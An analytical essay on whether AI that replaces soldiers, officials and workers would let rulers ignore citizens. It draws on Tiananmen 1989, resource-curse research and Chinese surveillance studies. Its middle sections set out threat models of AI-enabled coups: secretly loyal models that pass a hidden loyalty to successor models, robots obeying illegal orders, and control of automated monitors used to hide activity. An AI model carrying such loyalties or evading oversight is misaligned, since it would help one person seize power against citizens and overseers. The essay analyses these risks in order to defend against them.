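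On 18 May, Xu left a Beijing hospital to receive an order at the regional military headquarters. He commanded the elite 38th Group Army, and was told to bring 15,000 of its troops into the capital by 20 May, with weapons and at least 200 armoured vehicles, to enforce martial law. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English transcript of his trial, where Xu told the judges he had said that the protests needed a political solution, and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. In a war the battle lines are clear, he said, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history".

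However, he didn't try to stop his army. He telephoned the order to its political commissar, the party's representative in the unit, and said he wouldn't take part himself. He explained in court that he thought the unit should obey but that he was personally unwilling.

Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, reports that fellow officers persuaded Xu the following day to lead the troops after all, and he started giving instructions. He didn't know that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him. Witnesses claimed Xu had said that such an order should come from the state and not the party, which would have been a much more dangerous challenge. Xu denied saying this, and Torigian doubts that he did.

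The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without General Xu Qinxian. On 20 May, residents crowded the streets and stopped it from reaching the centre, and the army didn't clear the protesters by force until the night of 3 June. The residents delayed the operation far more visibly than Xu did. His superiors could replace him in a day, but they couldn't stop news of his refusal from spreading, and protesters handed out leaflets calling him a "Hero of Democracy". He went to prison and, according to Wikipedia's *Xu Qinxian*, lost his party membership and spent the rest of his life in exile in Shijiazhuang.

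Many others had doubts too. Torigian reports that seven retired generals called for a peaceful solution, and that most of the Politburo Standing Committee thought martial law was a terrible idea. Nearly all of them gave way to Deng Xiaoping anyway. The need for people's cooperation restrains a ruler only weakly if each person expects the others to cooperate.

Needing the army's cooperation still restrained Deng somewhat, since his side had to persuade officers, replace one of them and wait two weeks. With autonomous weapons that obeyed him, he could have skipped all of this. On the other hand, an AI model built to refuse orders to attack peaceful crowds might refuse in every vehicle at once, which Xu never came close to organising. With machines, far more depends on what their builders decide about obedience before a crisis.

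### Whom would the machines obey?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, as long as other forces did not intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Forethought worries that AI could make soldiers' loyalty irrelevant if it does their work and is openly loyal to a leader, if it is secretly loyal to someone, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

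An American president could most easily justify asking for AI systems that are openly loyal to him, because he is already commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces buy robots in a hurry because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey his illegal orders. A president could also use AI to replace civilian officials who might delay an order, leak it or resign. He could bring AI development into a secret government project and restrict its best systems to a few officials. Forethought imagines a president using such a system to find legal loopholes, run perfectly targeted campaigns and win landslides before dissolving the legislature, all without violence.

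The head of an AI company has no army to command, so secretly loyal AI would be more useful to him. He might first replace most of his researchers with AI that follows any legal instruction, then tell it to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, which may not be illegal. Each model would pass that loyalty on to its successor, and after several generations the armed forces might buy weapons that one of these models helped to design. Those weapons would obey his orders instead of their officers' orders.

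Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers today's deception basic and easy to discover. Putting a secret loyalty into a leading model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Better AI could remove both obstacles, although it should also improve the tools for finding hidden loyalties. The company head needs every step of a long plan to work. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, would succeed about 3 percent of the time. But these odds are invented, and he would have other options, such as hacking the army's robots or secretly building his own in automated factories.

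A Chinese leader who already commands the party and the army would want AI to help him keep power, since he doesn't need a coup to gain it. Xi could easily demand open loyalty from AI systems, because the party already insists on absolute control of the army. Torigian quotes an internal speech in which Xi said the party got through 1989 because the military stayed loyal and "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". Secret loyalties in AI systems would threaten Xi more than they helped him, because a company founder or a party rival could use one against him, as could the official running his most advanced AI project if that official had better access to it than Xi did.

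In all three cases, the people who helped the ruler would also be in danger. Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could later replace even close allies with AI. In the worked example, a ruler who uses AI to get by with 50 supporters might later need none, and would then not have to pay anybody. Supporters who understood this would have a good reason not to help, but each might hope to be among the last to be replaced.

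### How many people can AI companies already do without?

AI companies may be the first organisations to replace most of their skilled staff, because much of their work is software and they have the best models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

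Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

The company says people still choose the goals and are better at judging which problems matter. It tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

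A later measure covers whole tasks instead of code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

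METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked part of this picture when Anthropic invited it to look at internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, and researchers used the models mostly as assistants, not replacements. METR also said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that best supported METR's conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

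These figures don't measure how many employees Anthropic could lose and still function. The staff who remain essential might gain power for a while, because each of them would be harder to replace. But a smaller group is also easier to bribe. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, and an executive could hardly have bribed them all or kept a secret from them. An executive who needed only 20 people could make each of them extremely rich.

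People already see only a tiny part of what Anthropic's AI does. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. A separate system picked out roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of those reached a person. Automated monitoring is probably the only practical way to supervise so much work, but it would let an executive who controlled the monitors hide a great deal from his staff.

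AI's ability to write code is a poor guide to how soon it could replace soldiers or police officers, whose work is physical. A ruler may be able to replace programmers years before she can replace human soldiers. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it says robots still need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

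### Could AI be built to refuse?

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or make an AI system secretly loyal to someone. It also wants armies to send orders to AI through several officers, so that no single person controls enough machines to take over. Even if machines replaced every soldier loyal to a president, these rules could prevent him from using the machines to stay in office.

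For this to work, the law has to forbid what the ruler wants to do, and somebody has to settle what the law means when a president and a court disagree. Forethought admits that it is unclear how an AI should behave in a constitutional crisis, or when it lacks the facts to judge whether an order is legal. Armies may not want machines that can overrule their commanders. The appeals court in Washington has accepted that the Defense Department may treat a supplier's built-in restrictions as a security risk. Chinese law is a much weaker basis for such rules, since it puts the party in charge. Xu got into serious trouble partly for suggesting that the National People's Congress might discuss the order.

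AI systems also have to follow the rules they appear to follow. Forethought recommends audits by outsiders who can examine a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. Companies would also need security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering with a model. They would probably resist both measures, because they would have to guard against their own chief executives and show outsiders their most valuable secrets.

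Another way to protect citizens is to spread powerful AI among many holders. If an army bought its AI from several independent companies, a secret loyalty in one company's models wouldn't control all the army's weapons. Congress, the courts and the public could use their own AI to check what a president's AI was doing. This would require several developers to stay close in ability, and decisive AI would mean that one had pulled far ahead. The holders would also have to remain rivals, because a president and a few chief executives could agree to share power. Some abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, so Forethought would share general strategic advice widely but limit access to the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, to a group of staff, auditors and officials. That group would still be larger than the one that would otherwise have them.

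A determined ruler could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract with a supplier, are hard for one person to remove, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. It also argues that people who don't know who will end up in command, including the powerful, should all want protections now. That argument should appeal to an American president, the leaders of Congress and the heads of five AI companies, since each has reason to fear that one of the others will take command first. It's less likely to persuade Xi, who can expect to be in command himself.

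## Do rulers who need citizens less listen to them less?

Some governments need their people less than others. A government that sells oil can raise money without taxing many workers. A government with good digital surveillance can find its opponents without a large network of informers. If rulers neglect people they don't need, we would expect these governments to already listen to their citizens less than other governments do.

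### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

A rentier state is a country whose government lives largely on money from abroad, usually from oil, that few people work to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 (least democratic) to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of its economy. He held constant its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic it had been five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil ended up less democratic. By Ross's estimate, fuel exports worth 46 percent of the economy, as in Kuwait, would lower a country's score by about 1.6 points compared with a similar country that exported none.

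Ross considers three explanations, which could all be true. A government with oil can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say, and it can quieten critics with jobs and benefits. It can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that help people to organise and to bargain with those in power. AI income could have the first two effects too, and the third might be worse with AI, which could take away skilled jobs that people already have. Ross also quotes an objection to the tax argument from the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy, though it had led to revolts.

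Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. Autocracy might also increase dependence on oil, since an autocrat who ruins the rest of the economy raises oil's share of it even if oil sales don't grow. Researchers can address the first problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the link between oil and democracy was no longer statistically significant.

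Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centered their method on fixed effects and collected data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected, since most had become more democratic over time.

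Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then used Haber and Menaldo's data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found strong evidence that oil harmed democracy after the late 1970s, but not before. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person moved to democracy at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries democratized more than twice as often, or five times as often if the threshold is $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also point out that measuring oil's effect on 53 countries requires comparing them with countries that had no oil, which became democratic much faster.

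Any turning point from 1982 to 1990 gives a similar result, which eases the worry that the year was chosen to fit the data. There is also a good reason for the change. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money started going to rulers. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), still found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. He is defending his own theory, but he and Andersen seem to have the stronger case.

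If they are right, who receives the income from AI matters a great deal. American AI companies are now in a similar position to foreign oil companies before the 1970s, since they receive the income and the government gets only taxes. Nationalisation would give the government a large income that didn't depend on citizens' work, although Congress would still have to approve how the president spent it. China's leaders could more easily take the income from Chinese companies. But if an American company kept both the income and command of decisive AI, its chief executive, rather than the government, would hold power without needing anyone's taxes.

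*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Dunning's explanation is that rich people in very unequal countries fear democracy because poorer voters might tax them heavily, and they fear it less when oil can pay for schools and pensions. Similarly, AI income might make wealthy Americans or Chinese more willing to let other people vote on how to spend public money. That would give citizens more influence only if the wealthy still had some power over the ruler.

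### Norway had a parliament first

Norway ranked between Syria and Iran in Ross's list of the countries that relied most on oil in the mid-1990s, yet it was one of the most democratic countries in the world. Norwegian men had won the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found a large oilfield in Norwegian waters in 1969. Parliament taxed the oil companies heavily and put most of the money into a public fund, and by convention the government spends only about the fund's expected return each year. Norwegians still pay high income taxes, so the government still depends on their work.

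Botswana is another such case. It was already holding competitive elections when its diamond mines opened in the 1970s, and it has held them ever since, although it tops Ross's list of countries that rely on minerals other than fuel. Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, cites Botswana and Norway as examples of countries that have also done well economically out of their resources.

Most of this research is about whether dictatorships with oil become democracies, so it is more informative about China than about the United States. If AI income works like oil income, it would make a democratic China less likely. The research contains much less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Norway's experience is encouraging for Americans because the United States, like Norway before oil, had elections and courts before it had any income from AI.

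Venezuela shows the danger of relying on that. It had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. After a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003, he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees and used the company's income for social programmes that many poor Venezuelans valued. When several million people signed a petition to remove him, his government circulated a searchable database of their names through the bureaucracy. The earnings of people on the list later fell by 5 percent. Oil wasn't the only reason Venezuelan democracy decayed, but it gave Chávez the money to reward supporters and punish opponents.

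Alaska is a more modest American example. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's oil income in a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received an equal yearly dividend. Residents don't have to work or support the governor to get it. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a serious budget shortage, cut the payment by about half to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Walker was unpopular enough afterwards to abandon his campaign for a second term. So even a popular payment that a law has promised for decades depends on who holds office, though Alaskan voters could still punish a governor for cutting it.

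Norway's institutions worked because people carried out their orders. Officials collect the taxes that parliament sets, and soldiers would be unlikely to help a prime minister who closed parliament to get at the oil fund. Oil gave the government money but didn't replace those officials and soldiers. AI might both provide money and replace them, so having institutions before the income arrives would protect Americans less than it protected Norwegians, unless Americans also settled in advance whose orders the machines would obey.

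### Generosity without power in the Gulf

Gulf monarchies such as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar show that a government can give its citizens generous benefits but very little political power. Their citizens pay no personal income tax, and many have secure government jobs, free health care and help with housing. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Qatar held its first national legislative election in 2021. In 2024 it held a referendum on abolishing these elections, and the government reported that about 90 percent of voters had agreed.

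A person who cared only about income might rather be a citizen of Qatar than of most democracies. That may be a reason to hope that a ruler with decisive AI would share the income it produced even if nobody could vote, but how strong a reason depends on why Gulf rulers share theirs. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including half a million homes, higher pay for state employees, and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. The timing suggests that he was worried about revolt and responded with both benefits and repression. A ruler whose machines could defeat any revolt would lack that motive. Gulf rulers may also be generous because they feel obliged to fellow citizens or want their admiration. Those motives could survive, but nobody has been able to measure them separately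 from fear.

The region's migrant workers don't share in this generosity. Foreigners make up nearly 90 percent of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers, drive the taxis and clean the houses, but hardly any can become citizens. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay in the country depends on an employer, who could traditionally also stop the worker from changing jobs or leaving. After years of foreign criticism, Qatar removed most of these restrictions before the 2022 football World Cup and introduced a minimum wage worth about $275 a month. But in August 2022 it deported some of the workers who had protested in Doha about months of unpaid wages.

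The treatment of migrant workers in the Gulf is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that states look after people because they need them. Gulf economies would stop without migrants, while many citizens hold government jobs that the economy hardly needs. Migrants have little influence because employers can replace any of them with another recruit from Nepal or Bangladesh, and the police can deport protesters. Work gives people influence only if they can strike together and are hard to replace or expel, and AI would make almost everyone easier to replace.

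Citizens who benefit from such a system also have a reason to keep others out of it. If a government has $30 billion a year to hand out, it could give 300,000 citizens $100,000 each, but 3 million residents only $10,000 each. A ruler can also shrink the group by revoking citizenship, as Kuwait has done to tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. An American or Chinese ruler who promised an AI income to "every citizen" would have a similar power unless someone else decided who counted as a citizen.

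Gulf rulers still need soldiers and police, but some can recruit them from abroad. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni Muslim, while most of the country's citizens are Shia. The government has long recruited police from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. In 2011, those forces put down mass protests after Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived to support the government. Foreign police have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd, so they may be more willing than local police to use force against it. The government still has to pay them, though, and they can disobey orders.

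### Does surveillance replace welfare?

Surveillance gives a government information instead of money, and in China researchers can compare places that got it early with places that got it late. *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, by the political scientist Xu (2020), begins with a dictator who doesn't know who his most determined opponents are, because they hide their views. Suppose 10,000 people in a county are unhappy enough to join a protest, but only 100 would organise one. If the police can't tell who the 100 are, the county government has to dissuade the other 9,900 from joining, perhaps with better clinics or higher welfare payments. Giving people benefits so that they don't protest is called co-optation. Once the police can identify most of the 100, they can detain or threaten them, and the county can spend less on everybody else.

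Xu tested this theory with the Golden Shield, a police surveillance project that the central government has funded since 2001. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If someone on the police watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the authorities, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

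By 2005, about 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase. Xu used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how spending changed after 2005 in those prefectures' counties with how it changed in other counties. To study the cameras, he compared 660 pilot counties, which received cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012, with the rest.

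| Outcome | Difference in counties with the new surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Recorded political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county each year, where the average was 0.13 |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Spending on agriculture | About 10 million yuan lower per county |
| Spending on education | No clear difference |
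| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |

Welfare spending rose everywhere, but it rose less where the police had the new system, which is why the welfare figures are lower. The range for security spending comes from two statistical models. If either is right, the true effect should lie between their estimates. The increase in prisoners is proportionally large but amounts to only about one extra recorded arrest a year for every ten pilot counties. The increase remains when Xu leaves out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where arrests are most common.

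These results fit the theory well, but surveillance may not have caused all of them. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended. Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from awards that the police ministry gave for excellent work, and a police force good enough to win an award may also be good at getting a bigger budget. He found that spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2005, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The evidence about the camera pilots is more mixed. The pilots had no detectable effect on welfare centres or school enrolment, and some of the clearest declines were in harvests of grain and oil crops. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farmers, but they could also have fallen because pilot counties were turning farmland into suburbs.

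Counties might also have spent less on welfare because they had spent more on the police. Xu rejects this because the shortfall in other spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending. However, his total includes education, and the estimated shortfall there could easily be due to chance. Without education, the shortfall is about 40 percent larger than the security increase. His reply is reasonable, but some of the money may have moved from one budget to the other.

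If Xu is right, surveillance weakens one of the few ways Chinese citizens can exert influence. County officials answered letters more often when the writer hinted at collective action, but they would have less reason to answer if the police could already identify potential organisers.

Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships without large oil incomes, because a government short of money has the most to gain from replacing expensive benefits with cheap arrests. A ruler with decisive AI might be more like a Gulf monarch, rich enough to watch everyone closely and still pay them well. Xu's county evidence therefore applies better to the years before AI makes a government rich. After that, a ruler could afford generous benefits, but surveillance would also make it safe to withhold them.

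### Facial recognition and protest

More recent evidence covers AI itself. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between police or other security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more of this AI. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest than usual (about 18 incidents in three months), purchases in the next three months were 0.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7.

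It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it seem to cause protests. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues had a computer search combinations of 18 weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, for those that predict unrest on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places whose police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras.

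Purchases of facial recognition by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect of this kind, so the explanation probably isn't just that modern, well-run places have fewer protests. But the estimate for police purchases is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the model it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. Although the weather was close to random, the police chose how much to buy, and places that bought more may also have dealt with unrest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several such differences, including police recruitment and local leaders' chances of promotion, and found that none explained the result.

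Only about a quarter of the incidents that Beraja and colleagues counted as unrest were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censors could have hidden some incidents from the news, although the results were similar for all three types. Fewer incidents may not mean that the government had stopped listening, since the study didn't measure whether officials also acted on people's complaints. The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps police contain unrest, but the evidence that governments then spend less on citizens still comes mainly from Xu's older data.

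### The people behind the cameras

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, counting part-time informers. Digital surveillance needs far fewer people to collect information, but the state still needs people to act on it. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe surveillance under Xi as a combination of digital technology and grassroots organisations. In Xinjiang, where the government has watched and detained Uyghurs on an enormous scale, a police computer system flags people whose behaviour it rates as suspicious. Yet the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after August 2016, according to the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold.

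Elsewhere, AI may already be replacing some police. Beraja and colleagues found that in the year after police forces bought facial recognition, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Language models could take over some of that desk work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that surveillance systems in China and Iran already involve tasks these models do well, such as classifying text and working out who knows whom. A model could read millions of private messages, more than any police force has the staff for, but officers would still have to make the arrests until robots could.

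Surveillance can also keep those officers from having to choose sides. The United States Institute of Peace's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) argues that these technologies give peaceful protesters fewer chances to win over people who serve the regime. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused orders to send his troops to confront the crowds in Beijing. If the police had quietly detained the organisers that April, the crowds might not have gathered, and he might never have received those orders.

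The United States has powerful surveillance too, but Americans have had some success in limiting it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended that programme two years later. It has been less willing to restrict the agency's collection of foreigners' messages, which also picks up Americans' messages to them. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searching that material for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

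Even in a democracy, people may become more careful when they think the government is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism got fewer views after Snowden's disclosures. This effect is much milder than the arrests in Xu's data, and some of the readers weren't American. Congress and the public could react to the phone programme only because Snowden disclosed it. He was able to do so because the agency needed thousands of people with access to its secrets. An agency that used AI for their work would employ fewer people who could leak them.

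## What would a ruler do once citizens could no longer constrain them?

Suppose that AI systems have replaced soldiers, police officers and tax officials, that all of these systems obey one ruler, and that no election, strike or revolt could remove her. She could give citizens the 60 percent of AI income they want, but nobody could stop her from keeping all of it. Her choice would depend on what she wanted, whom she listened to and who she thought deserved a share.

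### Why a secure ruler might be kind

Some people are hopeful that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would be less repressive. Dictators censor and jail people largely because they fear losing power, and such a ruler wouldn't have that fear. If small drones could stop any violent rebellion, she could let people say whatever they wanted about her.

Generosity would also cost a ruler very little. If AI made an economy a hundred times bigger, 1 percent of its output would equal everything the country produces today, or roughly $90,000 a year for every American and $14,000 for every person in China. She could end poverty with that 1 percent and spend the rest however she liked. On this argument, even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people would do so.

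People who expect unconstrained rulers to behave well disagree about how much it matters whether the United States or China leads. Some think the country hardly matters, since most people who aren't psychopaths would use such power mainly to help others. Others think people would live fairly well under an all-powerful Communist Party but still prefer an American lead, because they believe the best futures require moral progress that a party dictatorship would hold back. A bolder version of the optimistic view is that secure power would gradually make rulers better people, because they would no longer have rivals to fear.

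All these versions require some kindness from the ruler, because self-interest would protect people only while they produced something worth taking. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligent AI that cared nothing for humans would have reason not to ruin them. The argument borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocracy, so it also applies to a selfish human. Suppose people make 100 units a year if they expect to keep half, but only 10 if they expect to keep nothing. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. A ruler who takes half gets 50 every year, so after three years she has 150 units rather than 120. A patient ruler therefore leaves people enough to keep them working.

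Thompson thinks the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee to a rival, and the AI doesn't care about the future. He adds that people could refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. But decisive AI already removes punishment and rivals, and refusing to work gives people no bargaining power if machines do the work better. People would still take up land and electricity. If AI could make 200 units a year with those resources, a selfish ruler would give up her 50 and take the resources.

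### Mao, Deng and Gorbachev

The behavior of past rulers is only a partial test of the hopeful argument because, as a commenter on *Alignment to evil* points out, nobody has ever held power as complete and secure as a dictator with superintelligent AI would have. Another commenter doubts that such a dictator would stay psychologically human for long.

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that repression rises as a dictator gathers power into his own hands. We might expect it to fall if security made rulers gentler. But these dictators may not be secure, because a man who has purged his colleagues has made enemies and can't safely retire. Security could therefore still make rulers gentler, but repression would get worse while a ruler was on the way to secure power, and the ruler might take years to feel safe enough to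 relax.

Dictators also have reasons to repress people who can't threaten them. Xu notes that they want to prevent everyday protests because order helps the economy grow, and a growing economy gives them more to take. A ruler with an automated economy would lose that reason too, since protesters couldn't stop the machines by refusing to work.

Mao Zedong had little to fear from ordinary Chinese people after 1949. Yet his Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and farm collectively, led to a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people. Officials had reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, but Mao heard the truth from at least one person, his defence minister Peng Dehuai, who criticised the campaign in a letter to him in July 1959. Mao dismissed Peng, and the famine went on for about two more years. Optimists blame the famine on the false harvest reports and think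 an honest AI adviser would have prevented it. But an honest adviser helps only if the ruler is willing to listen, and a ruler who chooses her own AI can choose one that agrees with her.

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, is harder to interpret. He had lost some control over policy after the famine and may have feared that his colleagues would turn on him, which fits the theory that frightened rulers are the dangerous ones. But he also urged students to attack their teachers and party officials, which damaged the party he ruled through. He seems to have wanted to change how people thought as well as to stay in power. A ruler who wants to change how people think might keep interfering in their lives even if nothing could threaten her.

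Deng Xiaoping's market reforms helped to restore the party's standing, so kindness may not have been his motive. The hardest of his actions to explain by self-interest is his 1992 tour of southern China to defend the reforms against conservatives, when he was 87, had given up his formal posts and had little to gain personally. But the Soviet Union had collapsed about three weeks before he set out, and he warned that the party was heading for a dead end unless it improved people's lives, so the tour could also have served the party. Deng never offered the political freedoms that would have put the party's rule at risk.

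Mikhail Gorbachev is better evidence for the hopeful side. His predecessors had sent tanks to save communist governments in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 he let the governments of Eastern Europe fall. He also allowed contested elections at home, which weakened his own position. He was under pressure from a failing economy and needed Western loans, but a more ruthless ruler in the same position could have used the army.

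Gorbachev's decency was only one reason the Soviet Union ended mostly peacefully. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, though Gorbachev denied giving the order. That August, hardliners detained him and tried to take over the government. They failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which obedient machines would presumably have done.

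### People who are in the way

In Belgium, King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch who had to work with ministers and an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where no Congolese person had any say in how he ruled. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber, and the population may have fallen by millions. Since the same man ruled both countries, his personality can't explain the difference in how he ruled them.

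Rulers have treated people terribly even when they wanted only their land. A ruler with AI could therefore still mistreat people even if, as optimists can argue, he wouldn't need anyone's labour, whereas Leopold needed forced labour to get rubber. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 federal troops began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died. President Andrew Jackson, who had pushed for their removal, was popular with voters, many of whom wanted the land.

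A ruler with AI might have so much land and energy that she could easily leave people alone, at least once her machines could build in deserts or in space. The danger to people seems greatest before then, while they compete with data centres for electricity.

### Cruel rulers and true believers

The hopeful argument fails completely for a ruler who enjoys hurting people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry that such people reach power more often than others. They focus on four traits that tend to go together: manipulating others for personal gain, inflated self-importance, a lack of empathy and guilt, and pleasure in other people's pain. Most people have these traits slightly, but Althaus and Baumann believe Hitler, Stalin and Mao had them to an extreme degree. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims, which went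 far beyond what his own safety required.

These traits can help someone rise to power, because people who have them often crave power and fame. The most dangerous of these people also have enough self-control to hide what they are like, and many dictators have convinced others that they were selfless. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that a clever liar can't cheat. Asking someone's former colleagues about them might work where an interview wouldn't.

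The evidence linking rulers' cruelty to atrocities has weaknesses. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters than in leaders who did good. Political instability and extreme ideologies might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. And power doesn't always go to the cruel. Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, for example, rose in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well. But even a small chance of a sadistic ruler matters a great deal if nobody could ever remove him.

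A ruler can also do terrible things out of conviction. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatical ideologies helped cause eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800. It describes fanatics as people who are certain they have the truth, hate those outside their group and will use any amount of violence. The count depends heavily on judgments about which killings to include and how to group them, and fanaticism was never the only cause. But a fanatic's wish to punish unbelievers doesn't come from fear of losing power, so being secure in power wouldn't remove it.

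Ordinary people can hold frightening views about punishment too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan said that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evildoers should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. People often answer abstract questions carelessly, and answering a survey is very different from giving an order to an AI system. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ruler who shared ordinary citizens' values would be safe.

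### A large income and no vote

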